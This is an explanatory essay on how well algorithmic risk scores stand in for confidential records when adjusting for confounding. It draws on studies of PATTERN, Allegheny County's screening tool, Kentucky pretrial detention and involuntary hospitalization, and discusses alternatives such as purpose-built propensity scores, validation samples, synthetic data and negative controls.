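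A score that ranks people poorly can still work as a proxy. Each of the four groups has a different score, so comparing only people with identical scores still separates the groups correctly. A regression that includes the score as a linear term does not separate them correctly, because offending rises, falls and rises again as the score increases. If the score has hundreds of inputs instead of two, people from different groups will also end up with the same score, and then even comparing people with identical scores fails.

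Standard tests for racial bias can miss bias in the outcome data. The National Institute of Justice tested whether PATTERN was equally well calibrated for different racial groups and found statistically significant differences in 28 of 48 tests. On the scales for general reoffending, the tool overpredicted for Black women by 6 to 7% in relative terms and underpredicted for Native Americans by 12 to 15%. The tests compared predictions with recorded rearrests and returns to custody. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, a tool could pass all 48 tests and still overstate that group's offending.

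### When equally accurate models disagree

Even an agency with faultless records would have to choose among many models with about the same accuracy, and the choice could change a person's score. Singh and Castillo measured this effect in Catalonia by building 78 scoring systems from the same 43 characteristics of each prisoner and comparing how they classified people released in 2019. The systems all had similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups.

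Two of the 78 models picked at random gave a person the same classification 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. The other 30% or so were likely to return to prison according to some models and unlikely to according to others. Most of them were close to the threshold between the two classes.

Similar accuracy does not guarantee this much agreement. Two models that are each wrong about 35 of 100 people could make their errors on different people and so disagree about 70 of the 100. According to a formula Singh and Castillo derive, 78 models with that error rate could agree as little as 54% of the time. Earlier studies, including some of COMPAS data, have often found more disagreement than there was in Catalonia. Singh and Castillo think one reason may be their extra requirements, such as a rule that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a person's score.

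The result is only partly reassuring for researchers who use scores as proxies, because the study compared classifications, not rankings. Two models can both classify a person as high-risk while one scores that person just above the threshold and the other far above it, and a researcher who adjusts for the score uses the whole range. The weights on individual characteristics varied a great deal between the 78 models, so the scores may have differed more than the classifications did.

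Nobody can detect this problem with a single set of scores. An agency could calculate scores from several equally accurate models and let the researcher repeat the analysis with each set. If the estimated effect changed noticeably, the estimate would partly depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the models, on the principle that doubt should favour the prisoner. This lowered the share of people wrongly flagged from 43% with their first models to 28%, but raised the share of missed cases from 17% to 31%. The rule may be fair in a parole decision, but it would make the score a less straightforward proxy, because a low score could mean that all the models rated the prisoner low or that only one did.

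### Testing for inputs that the auditor lacks

An outsider can sometimes find out whether a score depends on information that the outsider does not have. This is useful when a company keeps its model secret, as with COMPAS, or when an agency's list of inputs may be incomplete. The auditor needs the scores, the outcomes and some characteristics of each person. The test has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the score from the auditor's characteristics, and calculate how far each person's actual score is above or below the prediction.
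2. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the same characteristics, and calculate its errors in the same way.
3. Check whether the two sets of errors are correlated.

If the score uses only the characteristics that the auditor has, and the auditor's models of the score and the outcome are both flexible enough, the two models' errors should be unrelated. If the score also uses other information that predicts the outcome, people with unexpectedly high scores will have more events than the auditor's outcome model predicts.

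Suppose a score correctly gives each person's probability of an event as 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.3H, where X and H are unrelated yes-or-no characteristics, each present in half the people. The auditor's data include X but not H. The best prediction from X is 0.25 + 0.2X for both the score and the outcome. People with H score 0.15 higher than predicted, and people without it score 0.15 lower. People with H also have the event 15 percentage points more often than predicted. The correlation between the errors in predicting the score and the errors in predicting the outcome is 0.32, but it would be zero if the score used only X.

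The test misses inputs that change the score without predicting the outcome, such as a typing error or an irrelevant field, because they create no correlation between the two sets of errors. It also misses inputs that can be almost completely predicted from the characteristics available to the auditor. A model that is too simple can produce a false positive, because both sets of errors will then contain the same missed pattern.

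A positive result may worry someone auditing a secret tool, but it is encouraging for a researcher who wants a proxy, because it means the score contains information about risk that the researcher does not otherwise have. Noroozizadeh and colleagues could run the test with the demographics and adherence records in their study. A strong correlation would support the idea that the county's scores add information, though it would not show that this information is related to missed medication.

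### The dispute over racial disparities in Allegheny County

A biased score can still improve on the decisions people would make without it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue for comparing a tool with what the agency would otherwise do. In Allegheny County the alternative was the judgement of hotline staff, who investigated Black children more often than white children with the same estimated potential for maltreatment. A researcher who read the case notes instead of using a score would rely on what staff like these chose to write down.

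Rittenhouse and colleagues make the strongest case for the AFST. They compared 79,725 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, in all of which staff could choose whether to investigate. Before the AFST, the investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for referrals involving Black children. The tool reduced the gap by 3.3 points overall. Among the highest-risk referrals, which staff investigate by default, the reduction was 6.0 points, about two thirds of the original difference.

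They also estimate that the tool cut the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. This result is less certain because it is significant only at the 10% level when they use the abuse referrals, which the tool could not affect, as a comparison group. Year by year, the overall gap in investigations fell sharply and then partly returned, but the reduction among high-risk referrals lasted. Two of the three researchers built the AFST and still work with the county, so independent confirmation would be useful.

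Other analyses are less favourable, or at least less clear:

- De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities. Their figures do show slightly fewer investigations of Black children and slightly more of white children, which is the same direction as the later result. They had less than a year and a half of data from after the launch, compared with about three years for Rittenhouse and colleagues, so they had less chance of detecting a modest change.
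- Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, studied a later version of the tool. They found that racial gaps in immediate decisions generally narrowed, but that some gaps over the next 180 days narrowed while others widened.
- Cheng and colleagues, whose 2022 study Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, compared staff decisions made with the tool to hypothetical decisions made by the tool alone.

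The 2023 evaluation has a serious timing problem because it compares referrals from before August 2016 with referrals from October 2019 to March 2021, a period that includes other changes in county policy and the first year of COVID-19. Removals within 180 days of referral fell by 33% both for investigated referrals where staff could use the tool and for abuse referrals, where the score played no part in the decision. The absolute fall was larger in the first group, at 2.7 percentage points compared with 1.5. The evaluators say they cannot separate the effect of the tool from the other changes.

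The comparison by Cheng and colleagues answers a different question, so it need not conflict with the others. As an invented example, suppose that the gap in investigations would be 11 points with staff alone, 15 points with the tool alone and 8 points with both. Staff and the tool would then each be reducing the other's disparity, so one can accept the favourable result for Allegheny County without believing that the score itself is unbiased.

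The findings may not apply to other places. In Eiermann's study of 121 counties, risk tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among Black and Hispanic children and increased it among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. The effects differed between counties. One would expect the increase among poorer children if the scores reflected how many records a family had, but also if poorer children were in more danger. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were about equally likely to investigate high-scoring families in rich and poor neighbourhoods.

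In the same dispute, Rittenhouse and colleagues used the AFST score as a proxy for risk, adjusting for it to find out how much of the racial gap in investigations reflected real differences in risk. After they had taken the allegations, the type of reporter and the children's ages into account, adding the score reduced the gap from 8.7 points to 6.4. The 2.3-point reduction may reflect differences in risk, or it may partly reflect past bias. If staff had investigated Black families too readily in the past, those investigations would have raised the families' scores, and adjusting for the scores would have hidden some of the bias that the researchers wanted to measure. Their estimate that does not rely on the score is larger, with a gap of 9 to 10 points among children with the same potential for maltreatment. This is only weak evidence that the adjustment hid bias, because the two estimates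 take different characteristics into account and the larger one uses foster care as its sign of maltreatment.

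## How score-based adjustment compares with stronger study designs

A researcher can check score-based adjustment against a design that does not require measuring every confounder, such as a randomized trial. Officials can rarely jail people or commit them to hospital by lottery, but many courts and hospitals assign cases to judges or doctors almost at random. Some judges detain more people than others, so chance affects who goes to jail.

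In a constructed example, a court randomly divides similar defendants between two judges. The strict judge detains 60% and the lenient judge 40%. Later, the police rearrest 31% of the strict judge's defendants and 30% of the lenient judge's. As with an algorithm's recommendation, dividing the difference in rearrests by the difference in detention gives the effect of detaining one person:

(0.31 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.05.

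Detention therefore raised the risk of rearrest by 5 percentage points among defendants whom only the strict judge would detain. The calculation again assumes that the judge affects rearrest only through the decision to detain, and also that the strict judge would detain everyone the lenient one would. It does not measure the effect of detention on defendants whom both judges would detain or both would release. An adjusted comparison usually includes those defendants, so the two methods can give different results even when both are correct.

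### Pretrial detention

*The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Lowenkamp, VanNostrand and Holsinger, 2013) studied 153,407 jail bookings in Kentucky between July 2009 and June 2010. Kentucky scored defendants on 12 factors, including criminal history and missed court dates, and classed them as low, moderate or high risk. The researchers adjusted for this risk level, demographics, type of offence, supervision status and county.

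The first analysis covered defendants released at some point before trial. Among low-risk defendants, the odds of a new arrest before trial were 1.39 times as high for those jailed two to three days as for those jailed no more than one day, and 1.74 times as high for those jailed 31 days or more. Among high-risk defendants, time in jail had no clear relationship to new arrests.

In the second analysis, which followed people after their cases ended, those jailed for the whole pretrial period had 1.30 times the odds of a new arrest within a year. Lowenkamp and colleagues describe this as "1.3 times more likely" to reoffend, but an odds ratio overstates the difference in risk when the event is common. Starting from the overall rate of 24%, an odds ratio of 1.30 corresponds to a rate of about 29%, an increase of roughly a fifth. They acknowledge that unknown factors could have caused both the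 detention and the later offending.

Adjusting for only three risk levels can leave differences in risk within each level. Suppose that half of the low-risk defendants have a 5% chance of a new arrest and the other half have a 15% chance. Judges keep 35% of the safer half and 65% of the riskier half in jail for an extra day or two, which doesn't change anyone's chance of rearrest. The rearrest rate will be 11.5% among those who stayed longer and 8.5% among the rest, an odds ratio of 1.40. This hypothetical odds ratio matches the Kentucky estimate for two to three days, even though detention has no effect in the example. The study's other covariates would have removed some confounding of this kind, but the published results don't show how much.

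The risk level may have worked even less well in the second analysis, because Kentucky designed it to predict what defendants do before trial. The odds of a new arrest before trial were 3.29 times as high for high-risk defendants as for low-risk defendants, but the odds of a new arrest in the year after the case ended were only 1.75 times as high.

A follow-up study, *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022), covered 1,487,107 people booked into Kentucky jails between 2009 and 2018. It again found more rearrests among people who had spent at least a day in jail, but no consistent relationship with missed court dates. The study also used regression discontinuity models, which compare people on either side of a threshold, with thresholds set at 24, 48, 72 and 96 hours in jail. Such a comparison is convincing when crossing the threshold changes how officials treat a person, but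 the study does not identify any such change at those hours.

People held in jail for one to two days had a 24% higher risk of rearrest than people released within a day. The risk was about 45% higher after three days and 38% higher after 19 days. If jail caused the rearrests by making people lose their jobs and homes, one might expect longer stays to do more damage. The similar risks after three and 19 days would be less surprising if the people released within a day had been less likely to be rearrested from the start. But a worker can also lose a job after three days' absence, in which case most of the harm would come early.

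Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used the assignment of bail judges, rather than a risk score, to estimate the effects of detention. Detention increased convictions, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. It reduced crime and missed court dates before trial, and had no detectable effect on future crime. Miller (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, adds that the data came from Philadelphia and Miami and that detained defendants also earned less afterwards. Dobbie and Yang (2021) describe the estimates as effects on "marginal" defendants, whose detention depends on which judge they are assigned.

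The results for pretrial crime have opposite signs, but the two studies compared different groups. Jail limits defendants' opportunity to commit crimes outside it, so comparing detained with released defendants will tend to show less pretrial crime among the detained. Lowenkamp and colleagues compared shorter and longer jail stays only among defendants who were released before their cases ended. Detention could easily prevent crime while it lasts and increase it afterwards.

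The results for later crime may not conflict either. If detention reduced crime before trial but left the total unchanged, crime after trial must have risen by the same amount, which would agree with the Kentucky study. The bail-judge study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the Kentucky estimates.

*No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) is a closer comparison because it also concerns Kentucky. Between 2013 and 2017 the state introduced automatic release for defendants with low risk scores and certain minor charges. Albright compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same counties before and after the change. This design is valid despite hidden differences between the groups, provided their outcomes would have followed parallel trends without the programme.

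The programme reduced eligible defendants' time in jail by about 42%, and the share released within a day rose by 13.7 percentage points. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 points. Pretrial rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. If the earlier estimates for low-risk defendants were causal, and the rearrest rate for a quick release were 10%, the increase in quick releases should have lowered rearrests by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points. Albright found a rise instead, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

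Besides shortening detention, the programme freed some defendants from paying money bail. They would have lost that money by missing court, so part of the rise in missed court dates may be due to the missing incentive. Albright separately estimated the effect for defendants who would otherwise have had unsecured bail, which they pay only if they break the rules. Automatic release got these defendants out of jail faster because they didn't have to wait for a judge, and it had minimal effects on their conduct. This estimate comes closest to testing shorter detention by itself, and it gives little support to the idea that an extra day in jail causes many new arrests.

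| | Lowenkamp and colleagues | Dobbie and colleagues | Albright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Kentucky | Philadelphia and Miami | Kentucky |
| Comparison | Defendants at the same risk level | Defendants with stricter and more lenient judges | Eligible and ineligible defendants, before and after a reform |
| Missed court dates with more detention | Slightly more after 2–3 days | Fewer | Fewer |
| Pretrial crime with more detention | More, after release | Less | No clear change |
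| Later crime with more detention | More | No detectable effect on future crime | Not studied |

Kentucky's system also differs from those of most other states. The state banned commercial bail bonds in 1976, and its judges set bail without hearing from prosecutors, so even a perfect estimate from Philadelphia or Miami might not apply there.

### Matching compared with randomized trials

A cleaner test starts with a trial whose result is already known and deliberately adds bias to its data. Campbell and Labrecque (2024), in *Panacea or Poison*, did this with ten criminal justice studies. Nine were randomized, and the tenth used a comparison group chosen before the programme began. The data sets averaged 573 people and 71 covariates.

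One researcher combined covariates that helped predict who received the treatment into a scale, then dropped everyone in the treated group who did not score above its average. The remaining treated people, about 42% of the original group, differed systematically from the comparison group. The other researcher, who did not know which covariates had created the bias, tried to remove it with seven methods of matching or weighting people by their propensity scores.

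On average, the adjusted effects were close to the original ones, but too large by 0.03 to 0.09 standard deviations of the outcome. The correlation between adjusted and original effects was at least 0.94 for every method. Agreement on individual findings was much weaker. Depending on the method, the adjusted result matched the original in direction and statistical significance for 48% to 68% of the 104 outcomes. Campbell and Labrecque (2022) recommend "cautious optimism" in *Panacea or poison*, a journal article on the project.

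The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. One study had an average effect of 1.34 standard deviations, while the others averaged between −0.19 and 0.25. Any method that reproduced the one very large effect would produce a high correlation, even if it ranked the rest badly. The adjusted and original estimates also shared the same comparison group and many of the same treated people, so chance errors in the trial also affected the matched result.

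Campbell and Labrecque consider the average errors small, partly because earlier work treated a difference of up to 0.24 as acceptable. That standard is too lenient for these studies because, apart from the one outlier, the average effects were typically about 0.13 from zero. An error of 0.09 could therefore substantially change the conclusion about a programme.

A more fundamental limitation is that the researchers built the bias from covariates in the data. The test therefore measures how well matching works when the records contain the source of the confounding, not when a judge or programme officer acts on something nobody recorded. The analyst also had dozens of separate covariates, and would have had much less chance of finding the right ones with only a single risk score.

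Evaluations of prison programmes can have another problem that this test did not include. Completing programmes lowers a federal prisoner's PATTERN score, so comparing released prisoners who have the same score can give misleading results. In a constructed example, each point for criminal history raises the risk of rearrest by 2 percentage points, and completing a programme takes 3 points off the score. A participant who has the same score as a non-participant must then have 3 more points for criminal history. A programme that does nothing will appear to raise rearrests by 6 percentage points, and one that lowers them by that amount will appear to have no effect. Using a score from before the programme avoids this, although the scoring errors in PATTERN would still leave some confounding.

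### Involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County

In one Allegheny County study, the researchers had the records themselves. For *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) could link court charges, autopsies, Medicaid claims, shelter stays and earnings for people whom doctors had evaluated for involuntary hospitalization. Welle is also an author of the schizophrenia study.

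The researchers examined 16,630 evaluations between June 2014 and the end of 2023. They included only first evaluations of adults under 65, because hospitals sometimes send returning or elderly patients to a particular doctor. For other patients, the next available doctor takes the most urgent case, and Pennsylvania requires the evaluation within two hours of arrival. Families and police therefore have little opportunity to choose the doctor.

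Doctors hospitalized 78% of these patients overall, but the rate was 64% for a doctor at the 5th percentile and 93% for one at the 95th. For each patient, the researchers used the doctor's other cases to calculate that doctor's tendency to hospitalize, and they compared patients who arrived at the same hospital during similar shifts. The method works like the example with two judges, but with 424 doctors.

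Several checks support the design. Patients' recorded characteristics predicted whether they were hospitalized, but taken together they did not predict which kind of doctor the patients saw. Different doctors handled the inpatient treatment, so the evaluating doctor had little other influence on what happened next. Among hospitalized patients, those whose evaluating doctor hospitalized more people were no more likely to have their stay extended by a court.

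The estimates apply to patients whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release. Emanuel and colleagues call these cases "judgment calls" and estimate that they make up about 43% of the people evaluated. Among these patients, hospitalization raised the chance of a violent crime charge within three months from 3.3% to 5.9%, an increase of 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 4.8). Deaths from suicide or overdose rose from 1.1% to 2.1%. Patients also lost earnings, and more of them entered homeless shelters, which suggests that the stay disrupted their lives.

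One sentence in the paper greatly exaggerates the influence of an individual doctor. It links a rise of 10 percentage points in a doctor's tendency to hospitalize with a rise of 2.6 points in violent crime charges, but the results table implies a rise of only 0.2 points. The 2.6 points are the effect of hospitalizing a patient.

The published figures also seem inconsistent. If 43% of patients were judgment calls with the risks given above, at least about 2% of everyone evaluated would have been charged with a violent crime within three months. But the rate among released patients was only about 1%, and an ordinary regression found no significant difference for hospitalized ones. One reason may be that the method gives little weight to patients whom only the most extreme doctors would treat differently, so the 2.6 points are not a simple average over the whole 43%. Sampling error may also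 have made the estimates too high. The study is stronger evidence that hospitalization harmed some of these patients than of how much it harmed them.

### Why ordinary regression gave a different answer

The ordinary regression, which compared hospitalized patients directly with released ones, showed no statistically significant effect on violent crime charges or deaths. A county that relied on it might have concluded that involuntary hospitalization was neither harmful nor helpful.

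Confounding is one possible explanation. If doctors tend to release patients whose higher risk of violent crime is unrelated to mental illness, the hospitalized patients would start at lower risk, and a harmful effect of hospitalization could raise their risk to that of the released patients. Emanuel and colleagues give a different example of what records miss. A doctor may notice that one patient intends to commit suicide while another only thinks about it, but a file of past diagnoses and jail stays doesn't contain that observation.

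The two methods may also disagree because they estimate effects for different groups of people. If hospitalization raised the risk of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points for the 43% of patients whose hospitalization is a judgment call and lowered it by 2 points for everyone else, the average effect would be almost zero and both estimates would be right. This is plausible because the patients whom every doctor would hospitalize may benefit most.

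In the county's records, about 34% of the judgment-call patients had an earlier criminal charge, compared with 22% of everyone evaluated, and 51% had visited an emergency department, compared with 30%. The researchers could repeat the ordinary regression with weights that make the whole sample resemble the judgment-call group on these characteristics. If the estimate moved towards 2.6 points, these differences would explain at least some of the disagreement. If it stayed near zero, confounding would become a more likely explanation, although the groups could still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

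Emanuel and colleagues also built their own risk scores from the county's data. They fitted one model for violent crime charges and another for deaths from suicide or overdose, using only the patients whom doctors had released, and then scored everyone. This is how a researcher should build a prognostic score, but they used the scores to examine whether hospitalization affected high-risk and low-risk patients differently, not to adjust for confounding. The scores predicted both outcomes poorly. In replies to a reader of Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), they said they had limited ability to predict risk from the data they could observe.

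The predictions may be poor partly because doctors released only 3,721 patients, and very few of those died or faced a violent crime charge. The result is still a reason not to assume that detailed county records contain most of what matters in a crisis. It does not directly test the schizophrenia study, which examined missed medication instead of a doctor's decision and whose scores predicted more common events.

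### Adjusting for risk in studies of discrimination

Studies of discrimination sometimes adjust for a risk score even when the full records are available. These studies usually test whether officials treat one group more harshly than another that poses the same risk. In a raw comparison, a difference in risk can look like discrimination. Adjusting for every recorded characteristic can hide discrimination, because it removes differences in treatment that follow from any of those characteristics, even those unrelated to risk.

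In a constructed example, judges detain 50% of defendants from one neighbourhood and 20% of defendants from elsewhere, although everyone is equally likely to miss court. Sixty percent of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants live in that neighbourhood, so the judges detain 38% of Black defendants and 26% of white defendants. Adjusting for neighbourhood eliminates this 12-percentage-point gap, which makes the judges look fair. Adjusting for risk leaves the gap unchanged, since all the defendants have the same risk.

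In risk-adjusted regression, the researcher first uses all the relevant records to estimate each person's risk of the event that the decision is supposed to prevent, then compares decisions about people from different groups who have the same estimated risk. A single number is useful here because it leaves out characteristics such as neighbourhood when they do not predict the event. But in a study of how detention affects later crime, leaving them out could leave confounding in place, because neighbourhood might affect both who goes to jail and what happens to them afterwards.

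The score still has to measure risk accurately. By the formula for remaining bias, adjusting for a score with a reliability of 0.6 leaves 41% of the confounding when the correlation between group and risk is 0.2. A gap of 10 percentage points that was entirely due to risk would still look like about 4 points of discrimination after adjustment. A score that reflects past bias can hide discrimination instead, as may have happened when Rittenhouse and colleagues adjusted for the AFST score.

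A judge may also respond to real evidence of danger that the score leaves out, such as a threat made in court. If such evidence is more common in one group, the adjusted comparison will count the judge's response as discrimination. Randomly assigning cases to judges does not fix this problem in the regression, because the records may still omit a judge's reasons for treating two defendants differently.

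## Ways to adjust for confidential records without releasing them

Researchers who use an existing score have to accept the outcome, period and records that its developers chose. An agency can often provide something more suitable without releasing the records. The alternatives range from building a new score for each study to publishing a page of documentation about the existing one.

### Scores built for the study

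An agency can fit a new score for a single study. The researcher specifies the patients, treatment, outcome and follow-up period. The agency uses records from before the treatment to estimate each person's propensity or prognostic score, and releases it with the person's treatment and outcome. For the 3-month snapshot in the schizophrenia study, Allegheny County could use records through month 2 to estimate each patient's chance of going without medication in month 3. Because those records predate the month 3 medication, adjusting for the score could not remove any of that medication's effect. A propensity score does not depend on the outcome, so the same score would work equally well for jail, death or an event eight years later.

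Health researchers have used such scores to combine data from organizations that cannot share their records. Rassen, Avorn and Schneeweiss (2010), in *Multivariate‐adjusted pharmacoepidemiologic analyses of confidential information pooled from multiple health care utilization*, studied patients who started the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel together with a common type of stomach medicine. Propensity scores were calculated separately for the patients in each of four data sources. Adjusting for these scores gave an odds ratio for heart attacks of 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.36), compared with 1.20 (1.03 to 1.41) after adjusting for the individual covariates. For procedures to restore blood flow, the two estimates differed by less than 1%.

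In a larger example, *Multivariable confounding adjustment in distributed data networks without sharing of patient-level data* (Toh, Reichman and colleagues, 2013) used data from 18 health plans to study a dangerous kind of swelling in people taking blood pressure drugs. One method grouped patients by propensity score and pooled only counts of the people still at risk when each case occurred. It gave a hazard ratio of 3.04 for ACE inhibitors compared with beta-blockers, while averaging the plans' separate results gave 2.98. This evidence is less direct because the study did not check either figure against pooled individual records, although the first method is mathematically identical to a standard survival analysis within propensity score groups.

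These results show that a purpose-built score can preserve most of the information about confounding in the records, but the records may still be inadequate. *Utility of automated data-adaptive propensity score method for confounding by indication* compared stents with surgery for blocked neck arteries in 5,254 Medicare patients. Evidence from a randomized trial suggested that the death rates should be about equal. Before adjustment, the death rate was 82% higher with stents. Propensity scores built from insurance claims reduced the excess to around 50%, and scores built from a clinical registry did about as well. Combining the two sources reduced it to 34% or 23%, depending on how the researchers chose the covariates. The true death rates for these patients may not be exactly equal, but the pattern suggests that each source lacked confounders that the other recorded.

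A prognostic score can leave more confounding than a propensity score because it works well only if the agency can predict the outcome well. Bohn, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Confounding in a Study of Oral Anticoagulants*, fitted prognostic scores to 39,209 patients who started warfarin before the newer blood thinner dabigatran was available. They then used the scores to compare major bleeding among 79,265 later users of the two drugs. The hazard ratio was 0.64 before adjustment, 0.76 to 0.78 with the prognostic scores and 0.83 with a propensity score. If 0.83 is right, the prognostic scores removed about 70% of the confounding.

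A dry run on the later warfarin patients gave a pseudo-bias of 6% to 7%, close to the gap between 0.77 and 0.83 and in the same direction. Its margin of error included zero, but the result would have given an agency some warning. The warning was stronger when Bohn and colleagues fitted the scores to smaller samples of the earlier patients. The pseudo-bias then ranged from 8% to 19%, probably because those samples had too few bleeding events to fit the models well.

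Which score works better depends partly on what share of people receive the treatment. Guo, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Machine Learning to Compare Disease Risk Scores and Propensity Scores*, simulated 25 situations. In one with 10,000 people, 5% of them treated, the estimate was wrong by 120% of the true effect with a propensity score and by 42% with a prognostic score. When between 10% and 50% of people were treated, the propensity score usually did as well or better. Both errors probably include some distortion from the odds ratio, which can change even without confounding, so the comparison between the two errors is more informative than their sizes.

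The main burden on the agency is staff time, because it must compute a new score for every new treatment or group of patients. The agency should also check whether treated and untreated people with similar propensity scores have similar records, and publish the averages. Some agencies may still object to releasing one row per person. *Data integration in causal inference* describes a coarser option, in which the agency groups people by propensity score and releases only the number in each group.

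### Running the analysis inside the agency

A researcher can instead send a program to the agency, whose staff run it on the full records and return only estimates and totals. This avoids losing information by reducing the records to a summary score. The researcher can also add or drop covariates and distinguish a hospital stay that began before a gap in medication from one that began after it.

Hospitals already do joint studies without sharing patients' records. For *Association Between Endometriosis and Autoimmune Thyroid Disease*, 12 Korean hospitals ran the same script on their own records and sent back only summary statistics. *Privacy-protecting estimation of adjusted risk ratios using modified Poisson regression* presents a method that also needs only summaries from each site and gives the same risk ratios and margins of error as an analysis of the pooled records.

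These methods combine data on different patients from several sites. Allegheny County's task would be simpler because its warehouse already links each resident's records in one place. Emanuel and colleagues, who include a county employee, have already used these linked records. According to J-PAL's *Allegheny County Data Warehouse*, outside researchers can also request the data, but the county may not release some of what it receives from school districts, emergency services and the state labor department. An internal analysis might avoid that restriction if the county's agreements with those sources allow it.

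The agency has to check the program and then the results, since a table cell that contains one patient can identify that person. A researcher who can't see the data will also make mistakes that take several rounds to fix. Secure research facilities reduce this burden by letting approved researchers work on the records directly and export only checked results. But America's DataHub Consortium reports that a secure facility for COVID-19 data was short of memory and could not easily run several processes at once. Such limits could matter for a study like the schizophrenia one, which fitted many models repeatedly.

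Working on site also gives researchers access to caseworkers' notes, which risk scores usually leave out. Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, used a language model to identify which drugs appeared in child welfare investigations in a Midwestern state. Agency databases often record only whether any substance was involved. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b, is small enough to run on two graphics cards, so no record had to go to an outside server.

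Among the records checked, a human reviewer agreed with the model on all of those it had marked for alcohol or opioids, 99% of those for cannabis or stimulants, and 92% of those for sedatives. Agreement was much lower for hallucinogens (56%) and inhalants (35%), which are rare and have ambiguous names. In one case, the model mistook acid used to prepare crack cocaine for LSD. When the model classified about 15,000 records twice, its results for each of the more common drugs matched more than 90% of the time. A researcher could use the reliable categories as covariates, though they reflect what a caseworker wrote and not necessarily what a parent took.

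### Measuring a score's error in a small sample

If the agency cannot open all its records, it may be able to open a few hundred as a validation sample. The researcher then compares each person's score in the sample with a better measure of the confounder. The squared correlation between the two is the score's reliability, which was missing from the schizophrenia study.

A few hundred people are enough for a useful estimate of the score's reliability. In a constructed example, a correlation of 0.8 in a sample of 400 gives an estimated reliability of 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.70. If the correlation between treatment and confounder is 0.5, adjusting for the score leaves between 36% and 49% of the bias. With a sample of 100, that range would widen to 31% to 54%.

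To correct the estimate, the researcher can then use the sample to fit a model that predicts the better measure from the score, the treatment and the other covariates. They apply this model to everyone in the study and adjust for the predicted values instead of the score. When the models are linear, this removes the bias caused by the score's errors, as long as those errors have no separate connection with the outcome.

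The better measure used in the sample determines which errors researchers can find. Comparing the scores with the county's full records would show how much information the scores lose, which directly tests the claim that they "capture" the missing covariates, but it would not show what the county failed to record. A clinician's interview would reveal both but would cost more.

The choice of whose records to review also affects which errors the review measures well. Perron and colleagues reviewed 900 records, 700 of which the model had marked for a particular drug, so their review measured false alarms much better than missed cases. To look for missed cases, they took 100 records in which the model had found no substance problem and screened them with a keyword search before the human review. Even if a check of 100 records finds nothing, the true rate of missed cases could be as high as 3%.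 In a study of missed medication, the sample should include plenty of patients from both treatment groups, because the county may know less about those who have lost contact with services.

With so few people, the agency could ask each one for consent. That would ease the legal problem, but severely ill patients may be less likely to agree, which would bias the sample.

### Synthetic data

Allegheny County has tried replacing its confidential records with synthetic data, which an agency produces by fitting a statistical model to its real records and drawing new records from the model. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Generating a Fully Synthetic Human Services Dataset*, the county did this because individual records were too sensitive to share widely. It worked with the Urban Institute (a research organization) and a data center at the University of Pittsburgh. Each row in the synthetic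 dataset describes a simulated person who used at least one county service in 2021.

The Western Pennsylvania Regional Data Center's *Synthetic Integrated Services Data* (2024) explains that the team generated several versions of the synthetic data and published the one that best balanced usefulness and privacy. The data center recommends the file for studying how people combine services and warns that it overcounts the use of some services and undercounts others.

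The county designed the synthetic data so that totals for each service would match the originals, but adjusting for confounding depends on relationships between columns. In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 patients miss their medication. Of those 200, 50 (25%) go to jail, as do 50 (about 6%) of the other 800. If the software generated the two columns separately, both totals would be right, but the jail rate would be about 10% in both groups. Good software models columns together, but a researcher can't tell from the synthetic file alone whether it has preserved a particular relationship.

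A more detailed model would preserve more relationships but might memorize real people's records, as the Urban Institute's *Utility Evaluation* points out. *Logistics and Reminders*, from the Urban Institute's training course, explains that calculating margins of error properly requires several synthetic versions, and that each additional release increases the risk of identifying someone. Allegheny County published only one version, and it covers only one year, which is too short for a study that follows patients for eight.

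Synthetic data are more useful for preparing an analysis than for producing the final estimate. A researcher can write and debug a program on the synthetic file before the agency runs it on the real one. *Synthetic Data and Validation Server* (Burman, 2021) presented a plan by the Urban Institute and the US tax agency to automate running these programs on the real data. Burman acknowledged that synthetic data were of limited quality at the time, comparing them to the Moog, an early electronic instrument that "didn’t create great music".

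### Outcomes that the treatment cannot affect

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the confounders can. If treated and untreated people still differ on it after adjustment, some confounding probably remains. Grimon and Mills used cancer visits in a similar way. This is one of the easiest options for the agency, which has to release only one more outcome and no covariates.

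A negative control could also help to estimate f, the share of the confounding that the schizophrenia study's scores removed. The researcher measures the gap in the control outcome between patients with and without medication twice, adjusting for demographics and earlier adherence both times but for the scores only once. Then

f = 1 − (gap with the scores / gap without the scores).

Suppose adding the scores reduces the gap from 5 percentage points to 1, so f is 0.8. With no over-adjustment, the causal survival forest's corrected effect at 3 months would be a loss of 1.9 event-free months. If the gap falls only to 2 points, f is 0.6 and the corrected effect disappears.

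This calculation works only if the same confounders affect both outcomes in the same proportions. Cancer would be a poor choice because a sudden psychiatric decline does little to cause it. An emergency psychiatric visit in month 2 would be better, since it is closely related to such a decline and cannot result from missing medication in month 3. For this check, the county would have to calculate the scores using only records through month 1. Otherwise the visit could be an input to the score, which alone would shrink the gap.

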